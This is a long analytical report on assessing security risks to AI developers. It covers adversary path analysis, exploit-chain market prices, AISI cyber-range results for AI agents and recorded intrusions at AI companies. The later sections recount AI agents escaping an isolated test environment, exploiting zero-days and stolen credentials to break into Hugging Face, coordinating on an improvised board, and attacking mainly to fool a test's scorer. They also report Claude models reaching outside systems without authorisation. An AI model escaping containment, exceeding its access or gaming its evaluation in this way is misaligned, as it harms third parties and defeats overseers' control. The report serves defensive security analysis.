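*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines insider threats to include employees who collaborate with foreign governments or criminal organisations, and asks companies to report on an attacker's means, motive and opportunity. This approach suits such partnerships, because a criminal organisation can provide the means and the money while the employee provides the opportunity.

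A developer's internal models can greatly increase the damage a malicious insider does. This undermines RAND's assumption that insiders have little expertise. An employee with access to a model that finds and exploits software flaws may need a syndicate only as a buyer.

### Whether the guards arrive in time

Feasibility scores and security layers leave out how long each step takes. Nuclear sites account for this with a method called adversary path analysis. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, developed a simple version called EASI in the 1970s. The analyst estimates how long each barrier would delay an intruder and how likely each is to raise an alarm, then looks for the path on which guards are least likely to arrive in time. Only the delay that remains after an alarm counts, so a fence that takes an hour to cut is of little use if nobody notices the cutting.

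Suppose a burglar wants to steal disks holding a copy of a model's weights from a data centre. If a step in the theft triggers an alarm, the alarm sounds as that step begins, and guards take eight minutes to respond.

| Step | Duration | Chance of an alarm | Time left before the burglar is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 minute | 50% | 15 minutes |
| Outer door | 3 minutes | 60% | 14 minutes |
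| Server-room door | 5 minutes | 80% | 11 minutes |
| Removing the disks | 4 minutes | 90% | 6 minutes |
| Leaving | 2 minutes | None | 2 minutes |

An alarm at the fence or at either door gives the guards enough time to interrupt the burglar, but an alarm at the disks comes two minutes too late. If the alarms are independent, the chance that the fence alarm and both door alarms fail is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so the guards interrupt the burglar 96 per cent of the time.

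If the burglar has help, a hacker can silence the alarms at the fence and the outer door, and an employee can open the server-room door immediately without setting off its alarm.

| Attackers | Chance that the guards arrive in time |
|---|---|
| Burglar alone | 96% |
| Burglar and hacker | 80% |
| Burglar and employee | 80% |
| Burglar, hacker and employee | 0% |

Either helper alone lowers the chance that the guards arrive in time by 16 percentage points. If only the employee helps, the fence and outer-door alarms still leave the guards ten and nine minutes, and if only the hacker helps, the server-room alarm still works. If both help, the only remaining alarm is the one at the disks, and the guards arrive after the burglar has left. A company that assessed the hacker and the employee separately would consider the site fairly safe against each.

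By the same calculation, money is better spent on delaying attackers at the disks than at the fence. Locked cabinets that add three minutes to removing the disks would leave nine minutes after the last alarm and raise the defenders' chance against all three attackers from 0 to 90 per cent. Adding three minutes at the fence would achieve nothing, because its alarm is silent.

The method also applies to a network. A limit on outgoing data delays the attacker, and staff respond by cutting the connection. If copying the weights takes 36 hours and staff can cut the connection four hours after an alarm, any alarm in the first 32 hours is early enough to stop the copying before it finishes. An attacker who can choose between the network and the disks would then prefer the disks, where defenders have minutes to respond instead of hours.

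Path analysis suits break-ins better than slow thefts by insiders, because it assumes that the attacker moves continuously from the first barrier to the exit. An employee can take one step today and the next in a month, which leaves no continuous timeline to compare with the guards' response time. Nuclear security specialists therefore analyse slow insider thefts separately. State attackers who keep their access to a network between steps pose the same problem.

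The inputs can also be badly wrong. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them 82 years old, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy's inspector general found broken cameras and a poor response to alarms. An analyst who assumed that the barriers and sensors worked as intended would have greatly overestimated the site's security.

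### People, buildings and networks in one model

Analysts can use path analysis to calculate how much an intruder gains from a hacker's or an employee's help, but they have to think of that help first. Portunes, a formal language that Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel published in 2010, represents the physical, digital and social sides of an organisation together, so that analysts can search systematically for attacks that combine them.

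A Portunes model is a graph of places, physical things (including people and computers) and data. Its connections record where things are, for example that a file is on a laptop, the laptop is in an office and a person is in the corridor. Each element has a policy about who may enter, take or change it. An attack is a series of actions that the individual policies allow but whose result breaks a rule of the whole organisation, such as a ban on certain data leaving it.

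The standard example of a combined attack is an infected USB stick that an employee brings into the building. The door policy lets the employee in, employees may carry small objects, and the computer accepts the stick. An attack graph built from a network scan would start at the computer and omit how the stick got into the building.

The same approach could represent the blended cases above. The model would have to include the neighbouring offices and the range of the Wi-Fi for the Washington intrusion, and that the head of security is told when malware is detected for the Suzhou one. These details are easy to add after an intrusion, but a company modelling one in advance would have to decide which neighbours to include and which of its own managers to treat as possible accomplices.

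Dimkov and colleagues showed that Portunes can express attacks across all three domains, but not that it predicts what real intruders do. Portunes has not been tested the way MulVAL was, when two teams attacked a network that MulVAL had analysed. A later European research project, TREsPASS, used similar maps of organisations to generate attack trees automatically, which saves work but relies on the same kind of information.

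Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel tested physical and social defences separately in a study of laptop theft at two universities, comparing records of real thefts with staged attempts to steal laptops. Cameras and access control had a limited effect, and employees' alertness did the most to stop thieves. Universities are much more open than a guarded data centre, so the result may not apply to the rooms where a developer keeps its weights. It is more relevant to ordinary offices, where a model could list every lock and camera correctly and still be wrong about whether anyone would challenge a stranger.

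## What does it cost to build and run a chain?

The earlier attack tree used invented prices because nobody publishes a rate for bribing a technician at an AI company. Software exploits do have public prices, advertised by some of the companies whose products they attack and by brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and resell them mostly to governments. A recent criminal case also shows what one broker actually paid.

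### Why one exploit rarely suffices

A modern browser runs each web page in a sandbox, a process with very few rights of its own. An attacker who exploits a flaw in how the browser displays pages controls only that process and cannot yet read the phone's messages. A full exploit chain, which takes the attacker from no access to full control of the device, therefore usually contains several parts:

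- an exploit that runs the attacker's code inside the browser or a messaging app
- a second one that gets out of the sandbox
- a third that gains the operating system's highest rights (privilege escalation)
- if the buyer wants it, a way to survive a restart (persistence)

The only system-level attacks on iPhones that Apple has observed in the wild come from commercial spyware, which typically chains many flaws in this way. Apple says such a chain costs millions of dollars to develop. Apple has an interest in describing its phones as hard to attack, but the brokers' offers are roughly the same size as its estimate.

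The price is also higher for a zero-click chain, which requires nothing from the victim, than for a one-click chain, which works only if the victim opens something, such as a link.

### Ten years of offers

Chaouki Bekrar founded the broker Zerodium in 2015. According to ForkLog, it was the first to publish its prices, and its customers were chiefly intelligence and police agencies in NATO countries. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* reports that Zerodium offered up to $1 million for an iPhone chain that year. Zerodium raised the offer to $2 million in early 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*. That September it offered $2.5 million for an Android chain, and CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, noted that this was the first time the Android price had exceeded the iPhone price.

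Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, offered up to $3 million in 2019 for an iPhone chain that needed no action from the victim, SecurityWeek reported. *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program* (Paganini, 2024) reproduces Crowdfense's later price list, which offers $5 to $7 million for the iPhone, $5 million for Android and up to $9 million for a chain that arrives by text message. The highest offer came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker, which raised its price for phone chains from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023, according to SecurityWeek.

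The price rose sevenfold between Zerodium's first iPhone offer and Crowdfense's in 2024, or about 24 per cent a year. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation made largely with AI tools, cites Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022) for a rise of about 44 per cent a year in brokers' top offers. At that rate, $1 million in 2015 would have become $27 million by 2024, nearly four times what Crowdfense offered. The higher rate may be right for other products or an earlier period, but not for iPhone chains over these nine years. The compilation also gives the wrong date for at least one court sentence, so its version of the finding needs checking.

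*Crash (exploit) and burn*, an independent study for the Atlantic Council (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), also found that zero-day exploitation is becoming more difficult and expensive. Technical difficulty accounts for only part of the expense, because middlemen with government connections push up prices in the American market.

Prices can also fall. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million. 9to5Mac (2019) quotes Bekrar as saying that iPhone exploits had "flooded" the market because so many researchers had started working on them full-time.

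### Apple's 2025 rewards

Apple pays researchers who report flaws so that it can fix them. In October 2025 it announced much higher maximum rewards for five kinds of attack:

| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click chain | $1 million | $2 million |
| One-click chain | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked phone | $250,000 | $500,000 |
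| Escape from an app's sandbox, past further protections | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Bonuses can take a reward above $5 million, although Apple told reporters that this was neither easy nor likely, according to SecurityWeek.

Apple said that its newer defences make working exploits harder to develop. It now bases rewards on what the researcher can demonstrate at the end, whatever route they took through the system, and pays proportionally less for single components. A researcher who can run code in the browser and also leave its sandbox can receive up to $300,000. The maximum rises to $1 million if they go on to gain near-complete control over what the phone runs. Apple therefore no longer values each flaw in isolation, which is how CVSS scores severity.

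### Does a chain cost more than its parts?

Crowdfense's list allows a rough test because it includes prices for both individual components and a full chain. The prices for the two Chrome components are in Paganini's copy of the list. Those for the Windows component and the full desktop chain are in Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege*, which collected them in early 2026.

| Crowdfense's offer | Price |
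|---|---|
| Running code in Chrome, still inside the sandbox | $200,000 |
| Escaping Chrome's sandbox | $200,000 |
| Privilege escalation on Windows | $100,000 |
| **The three parts together** | **$500,000** |
| **Full Chrome chain on a desktop computer** | **$1,500,000** |

The Chrome chain costs three times as much as its two parts combined, though the comparison isn't exact because the price list doesn't show whether the parts are for computers or phones. The same comparison can't be made for Safari on the iPhone, because the list has no price for iPhone privilege escalation. The two listed parts total $500,000 or $600,000 and the chain costs between $2.5 and $3.5 million, but the missing part may account for most of the difference.

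Pwn2Own, Trend Micro's hacking competition, also paid more for a chain. At its 2024 event in Ireland, an exploit for either a router or a network storage device earned at most $25,000. A team that went through the router to reach the storage device could win $100,000, twice the two separate prizes combined. The organisers set these prizes, however, and may simply have wanted to see more chains.

There are good reasons for a chain to sell at a premium. Its parts have to work on the same version of the software, and each has to leave the device in a state that the next can use. A chain is also harder to make reliable. Three exploits that each work 90 per cent of the time work together only 73 per cent of the time, and for the chain to reach 90 per cent, each part has to work about 97 per cent of the time. Buyers also have little use for a sandbox escape if they have no way into the sandbox.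 DeSombre Bernsen found that government customers prefer full chains.

Attack trees can underestimate the cost of a chain because an AND node costs the sum of its children. For the Chrome chain, that sum is $500,000, a third of the offer. An analyst can correct this by adding a leaf for the work of joining the steps. RAND left an attacker's skill at chaining out of its feasibility scores, and in this one case the skill seems to be worth up to $1 million. A state with good engineers could presumably save most of that by buying the parts and joining them itself.

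### Offers are not sales

All these figures are maximums. A host of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever recalled a slide by the exploit developer Mark Dowd that stressed the words "up to" in Zerodium's $2.5 million offer. Vendors' payments can also fall well short of advertised maximums. Apple has paid more than $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each, although several single reports earned $500,000. ForkLog reports that Google paid $605,000 in 2022 for an Android chain of five flaws, about a quarter of what Zerodium had advertised.

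The offers also pay for more than the discovery of a flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes them as prices for "exclusive, working capability", with the most money going to chains that work remotely, reliably and with little risk of detection. Much of the money seems to pay for secrecy. According to Trend Micro, Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much for a phone chain as researchers can win at Pwn2Own, where the vendor learns of the flaws and repairs them. Some of that difference must reflect quality, because a contest demonstration does not have to work for years against people who might notice it.

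### What Operation Zero paid Peter Williams

Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies, and became its general manager in October 2024. Starting in April 2022, he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury identified the buyer as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it the same day.

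Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* gives the terms of three contracts:

| Contract | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | About $240,000 | More money if the exploit worked and Williams kept it up to date |
| December 2023 | $2 million | In line with an offer the broker had advertised that September |
| June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at first, then two payments of $100,000 |

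In one case Williams also promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The contracts together were worth up to $4 million, or $500,000 per component. He received $1.3 million, about $160,000 per component, though according to Zero Day this may include only the initial payments.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* misleadingly compares this average, which covers the components Williams sold, with Operation Zero's $20 million offer for a full phone chain, and concludes that the broker advertised 124 times what it paid. Investigators could match only one contract with an advertisement, and those two amounts agreed. The larger gap was between the contract prices and the money Williams received, because the broker paid in stages and could stop paying if an exploit stopped working.

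Williams's prices were probably low partly because he was selling stolen goods under a false name and couldn't easily have found another buyer. He admitted that the thefts cost Trenchant $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the court later set the compensation at $10 million, Zero Day reported. By either figure, the broker paid a fraction of what the tools were worth to Trenchant.

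The theft resembled some of the blended intrusions in the previous section. Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, and Williams copied the code to a portable drive and took it out. When the company learned of a leak, it had Williams oversee the employee investigating, and the inquiry found no break-in. An attacker who wants a chain can sometimes get one by recruiting an employee of the company that builds it.

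Operation Zero's customers also may not have had the exclusive use they would expect at these prices. Williams once noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone, partly because different researchers often find the same flaw.

### Phones are not data centres

The best-known prices are for phones, but somebody who wants a model's weights is more likely to have to get through a firewall, servers and the software that separates virtual machines from each other. Crowdfense offers far less for most of these, according to Trend Micro:

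| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| Remote control of a Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix appliance | $100,000 |
| Privilege escalation on Linux | $100,000 |
| Remote control of a Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
| Escape from a virtual machine (VMware ESXi or Hyper-V) | $500,000 |
| Zero-click iPhone chain, for comparison | $5 to $7 million |

An appliance exploit, a Linux exploit and a virtual machine escape cost $700,000 in total. That is within RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million, whereas even the cheapest zero-click phone chain on the list would require an OC4 operation. If joining the three exploits tripled the price, as it did for Chrome, the chain would cost $2.1 million and exceed the OC3 budget. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that phone chain prices are a poor guide to how well a weight store is protected.

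Trend Micro argues that flaws in network appliances are underpriced for the access they provide, which makes them attractive to states that want to save money. The company sells security products, but its explanation fits the campaigns against Cisco and F5 equipment described earlier. Such flaws are probably cheap because they are easy to find, not because they are of little use.

Many intrusions need fewer exploits than this. In the first section's hypothetical example, the attacker used one known flaw, which cost nothing to find, and then logged in with a service account's credentials. Broker prices estimate the cost of attacking a company with no easier way in, and few companies are that well defended.

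### What each further target costs

RAND warns that market prices can mislead. A capable state reuses the exploits and infrastructure it already owns, so attacking one more target costs it far less than their purchase price.

If a state buys a chain for $5 million, it spends half of the OC4 budget. If it then uses the chain on 20 targets before anyone discovers it, the chain costs $250,000 per target, or a fortieth of that budget.

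The number of targets depends on how likely each use is to expose the chain. If that chance is the same every time, the average number of uses is one divided by the chance, counting the use that ends in discovery:

| Chance of discovery per target | Average number of targets | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | $100,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $250,000 |
| 20% | 5 | $1.0 million |
| 50% | 2 | $2.5 million |

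Even a state that bought its chain years ago bears a cost each time it uses the chain, because it risks losing it. A 5 per cent chance of having to replace a $5 million chain is an expected loss of $250,000, the same as the average cost. Against a developer whose monitoring would expose the chain 40 per cent of the time, the expected loss is $2 million. Good monitoring therefore makes an attack more expensive even when it detects the attack too late to stop the theft. But $2 million is very little for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, so a state that badly wants them would probably accept the loss.

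The real cost is lower than this estimate for three reasons. Defenders may find only one link of the chain, and a new sandbox escape at $200,000 is much cheaper than a new chain. An exploit can also keep working for months after a patch is released, because some victims are slow to install it. DeSombre Bernsen found that China deliberately prolongs the life of its exploits by continuing to use them after the patch is out. Finally, several governments may share the development cost by buying from the same company, although one customer's carelessness can then lose the exploit for the others. By her account, companies that sell to governments were behind around half of the exploited zero-days that Google detected in 2023 and 2024.

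A state can lose an exploit without being caught using it, for instance when the vendor rewrites the program. Once a zero-day is known, the vendor usually patches it. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, and all of them now have patches. The count necessarily leaves out undetected zero-days, which are the ones still giving attackers a return on what they paid.

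### What AI agents do to the labour cost

An exploit's price does not include the labour of the people who use it. After the initial break-in, somebody has to explore the network, find credentials and move from machine to machine, often for weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, to measure how much of this work AI agents can do by themselves.

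Its main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts. Reaching the end takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the second range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through both. The results from 2026 are as follows:

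| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None reported |

Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in the first test, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI treats the later results as evidence that a new version of the same model can be notably more capable. With only ten attempts each, a rise from three to six could easily be luck, but the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest improvement. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably too low for current models.

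In a chain this long, small improvements at each step greatly increase the chance of completing the intrusion. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that finishes 30 per cent of the time would succeed at each step 96.3 per cent of the time. To finish 60 per cent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step only 98.4 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tested the steps one at a time would hardly notice the difference and would miss that the agent had become twice as likely to complete the intrusion.

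The ranges were easier than a real attack in some respects. The models started after the initial access, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* points out, so they skipped the part for which brokers charge the most. AISI also gave them explicit instructions. A completion rate under these controlled conditions is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a company whose security staff respond to alarms, where an agent that sets one off could lose its access partway through the chain.

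The computing cost is modest. In a comparison that included openly released models, AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens. If a million tokens cost $5 on average, an attempt that used all 100 million would cost $500. At six completions in ten attempts, each completed intrusion would cost about $830. An expert who charged $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for the same 20 hours. The agent would be cheaper as long as tokens cost less than $18 per million.

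Spending more on computing power also yields more progress. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, AISI found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore brought roughly the same improvement.

Outside the ranges, AISI had several leading models search for weaknesses in a system where users run their own workloads. One model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's workloads and data without any action by the victims. AISI says the tokens used to find it cost less than £150, and the whole project less than £1,000. Its engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Attack graphs are meant to find combinations like this. At that price, a developer could have an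 agent look for new chains after every change to its systems, but anyone else with an ordinary account could do the same.

An attacker who wants to avoid being monitored by an AI company can use an openly released model. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the best models at hacking. The open models seem to have been about half a year or more behind in this kind of work.

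Real intruders had started using AI before these tests. In August 2025 the magazine *Phrack* published an analysis of a hacker's workstation. Trend Micro considers the hacker more likely to be aligned with China than with North Korea. The browsing history showed that the hacker used AI tools heavily to translate code between programming languages, review it and answer questions. These tools saved the hacker labour, but a person still ran the operation.

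### Has AI made exploits cheaper?

The published prices don't yet show whether AI has lowered the cost of building a chain. Crowdfense's list is from 2024, and Apple announced its rewards in October 2025, before AISI's newest results. Both buyers raised their prices as products became harder to attack, as one would expect if better defences had outweighed any help attackers got from AI up to then.

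If agents start to produce chains in large numbers, brokers' prices could fall as they did for the iPhone in 2019. But defenders can use the same agents to find and repair the same flaws, which would shorten the life of each chain. If the price of a chain fell from $5 million to $1 million but the chain worked against only four targets instead of 20, the attacker would still pay $250,000 per target.

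The balance will probably differ between products. Phones install updates quickly, so finding flaws faster should help their owners. Companies often take much longer to update network appliances, and some never do. An exploit for such an appliance could become cheaper to develop and still work for almost as long.

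## What do recorded intrusions at AI companies show?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, so these models and prices cannot be checked against confirmed cases. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no such case as of December 2025, and the companies involved in the main incidents of 2026 have not reported one.

Authorised recipients have leaked weights, though, in early cases that RAND mentions. The best known involved LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which appeared on a public forum about a week later. Nobody had to break in, so these leaks show little about how well a developer's defences would resist an intruder.

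The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate that somebody has secretly stolen a leading model. How far the empty record should lower that estimate depends on how likely a theft was to become public:

| Chance that a theft would have become public | Estimate after finding no public case |
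|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

If thefts from AI companies stay secret as often as the state attacks known to RAND's experts, the first row is the most realistic, and the lack of recorded cases is very weak evidence that none have happened.

Intruders have broken into AI companies for other things. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, the intruders were AI agents.

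### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. No human directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these stages:

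| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run reached the internet despite the restrictions |
| 5 to 8 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate with each other |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
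| 11 July | Agents exploited two zero-days at Hugging Face and ran commands on its servers |
| 12 July | They gained administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked computers) and collected more credentials |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own network again and gained administrator access to a research cluster |

The agents also used other companies' services on the way. They took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and kept it as a base. In a 28 July update, a week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data.

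Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrects OpenAI's first account, which described the aim as obtaining the test's solutions.

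The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's research cluster, so the public knows about that part only from OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their findings, but the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

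Details of what the agents reached emerged over time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. A month later, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) listed five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, internal credentials, a database, clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped, but Dubach points out that the agents may still have had the access to make one.

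Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face still did not know who the attacker was and had already reported the intrusion to the police when OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure.

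OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem much earlier without connecting them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the board or what it meant. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, 54 days after the first unintended internet access. Hugging Face took less than a week from the first use of the stolen credentials. The difference seems to depend more on whether anybody connected the warnings than on how many there were.

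### What a list would have predicted

RAND's list already had an entry for nearly every step of the Hugging Face intrusion. It includes exposed credentials, and RAND rates zero-days and the expansion of illegitimate access as likely to succeed even for OC3 attackers.

The team would not have learned how the steps fitted together. A leaked login to an ordinary account is usually a problem for the account's owner, but here an agent used such logins to find and combine flaws in the platform behind the accounts, which gave it control of several servers. The steps depended on each other, as they did in the first section's invented company, where a stolen password made a harmless-looking flaw serious.

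OpenAI's repair in early July is the clearest example of fixing one vector at a time. The team sensibly closed a known route and removed exposed credentials, but the agents were back on the internet the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. Hugging Face, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that language-model agents greatly increase "the number of paths an attacker can test" and the speed at which they replace failed ones.

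Finding and cancelling exposed credentials, a single item on a list, might have been enough to stop this chain at Hugging Face. But the agents were also trying to open accounts of their own, and nobody knows whether one of those would have worked as well.

RAND's description of attackers fits the case even less well than its list of techniques. RAND gives an OC4 operation 100 people and a year, whereas this break-in involved 700 agents and took days. The agents also started inside OpenAI's network, where the company had put them, so they had some of an insider's advantages there but none at Hugging Face.

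The agents' motive would also have been hard to foresee. RAND's scores depend partly on the attacker's willingness, and few experts would have expected anybody to break into another company to learn how a test is graded. Most of the agents already had the answer they were supposed to find, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

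### Entry through suppliers

In April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in the platform they worked on and got an access key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises Anthropic's August risk report, reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors did not reach the weights, customer data or the company's core network.

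This was a small blended intrusion, because people combined their legitimate access with a software flaw. It was much less serious than a theft of weights, because Anthropic could end the contractors' use of the model by closing the route, but could not have recalled a stolen copy.

More worryingly, Anthropic admitted in the same risk report that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have got hired by one of the vendors that did their own vetting. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these vendors. RAND gives candidate placement, getting the attacker's own agent hired, its lowest score for OC3. That score may be right for the developer's own staff but much too low for a vendor's. An attack graph that covered only Anthropic's own employees would have omitted this route, though a vendor job would only have been a first step towards the weights.

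Flaws in suppliers' systems or software can also let a developer's models reach outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during tests run without the models' usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. In the Hugging Face case, the first zero-day was also in another company's software, which OpenAI ran on its own network.

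### Copying a model without breaking in

Some rivals may not need a chained intrusion to copy a model's capabilities, because distillation requires only the model's answers, which any customer can collect through ordinary access. US agencies described such campaigns in September 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek.

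A list of single attack vectors works well for distillation. RAND's list has an entry for it, and a developer can choose defences for that entry without knowing what else the attacker can do. An attack graph of the company's network would add almost nothing, because the attacker queries the model through the same access customers use.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking. Its main defence is to replace some of the model's intermediate text with summaries, which are less useful for training. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defence "not yet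 highly robust" against attackers who deliberately try to get round it.

Distillation produces an imitation of a model, so it does not replace stealing the weights for an attacker who wants the original. If the attacker mainly wants the model's capabilities, either method can work, and an attack tree would join them with OR. Anthropic expects that making distillation and other legitimate access harder will make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. A developer that closes the easiest route should therefore reassess the next easiest.

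### How secure are OpenAI and Anthropic?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below Security Level 3 (SL3), which RAND designed to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story.

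News outlets differ slightly on the grade. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) also gives it as "at or just below" level three, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below that level. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

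Anthropic told the Financial Times that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a good objection to a precise grade, because SL3 requires two independent layers of security and an outsider can hardly tell whether one administrator account controls both. The reviewers may have missed weaknesses as well as strengths.

This is a poor objection to the main finding, because Anthropic had published much the same thing in August. Its risk report puts sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, outside the scope of its current protections. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop such attackers. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this is better evidence than two anonymous sources. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose defences Anthropic presumably knows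 only from outside.

The gap in capability between criminals and states may also protect these companies less than it used to. OpenAI's agents built a novel chain of zero-days against real companies within days, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A criminal group with such a model would still belong in OC3 by its staff and budget, but it could carry out attacks of the kind RAND expects mainly from OC4. In a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI-written exploits are only part of the danger, because AI makes attackers faster throughout the kill chain.

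### A few cases, chosen by circumstance

The documented case from July 2026 shows that AI agents can chain several flaws across two companies' real systems, a question that AISI's tests on simulated networks had left open. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens or how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes. AISI did this by accident in late July, when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times and the models acted against real targets on the internet in ten runs, or 8 per cent. But AISI had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access, so the figure does not apply to models in ordinary use.

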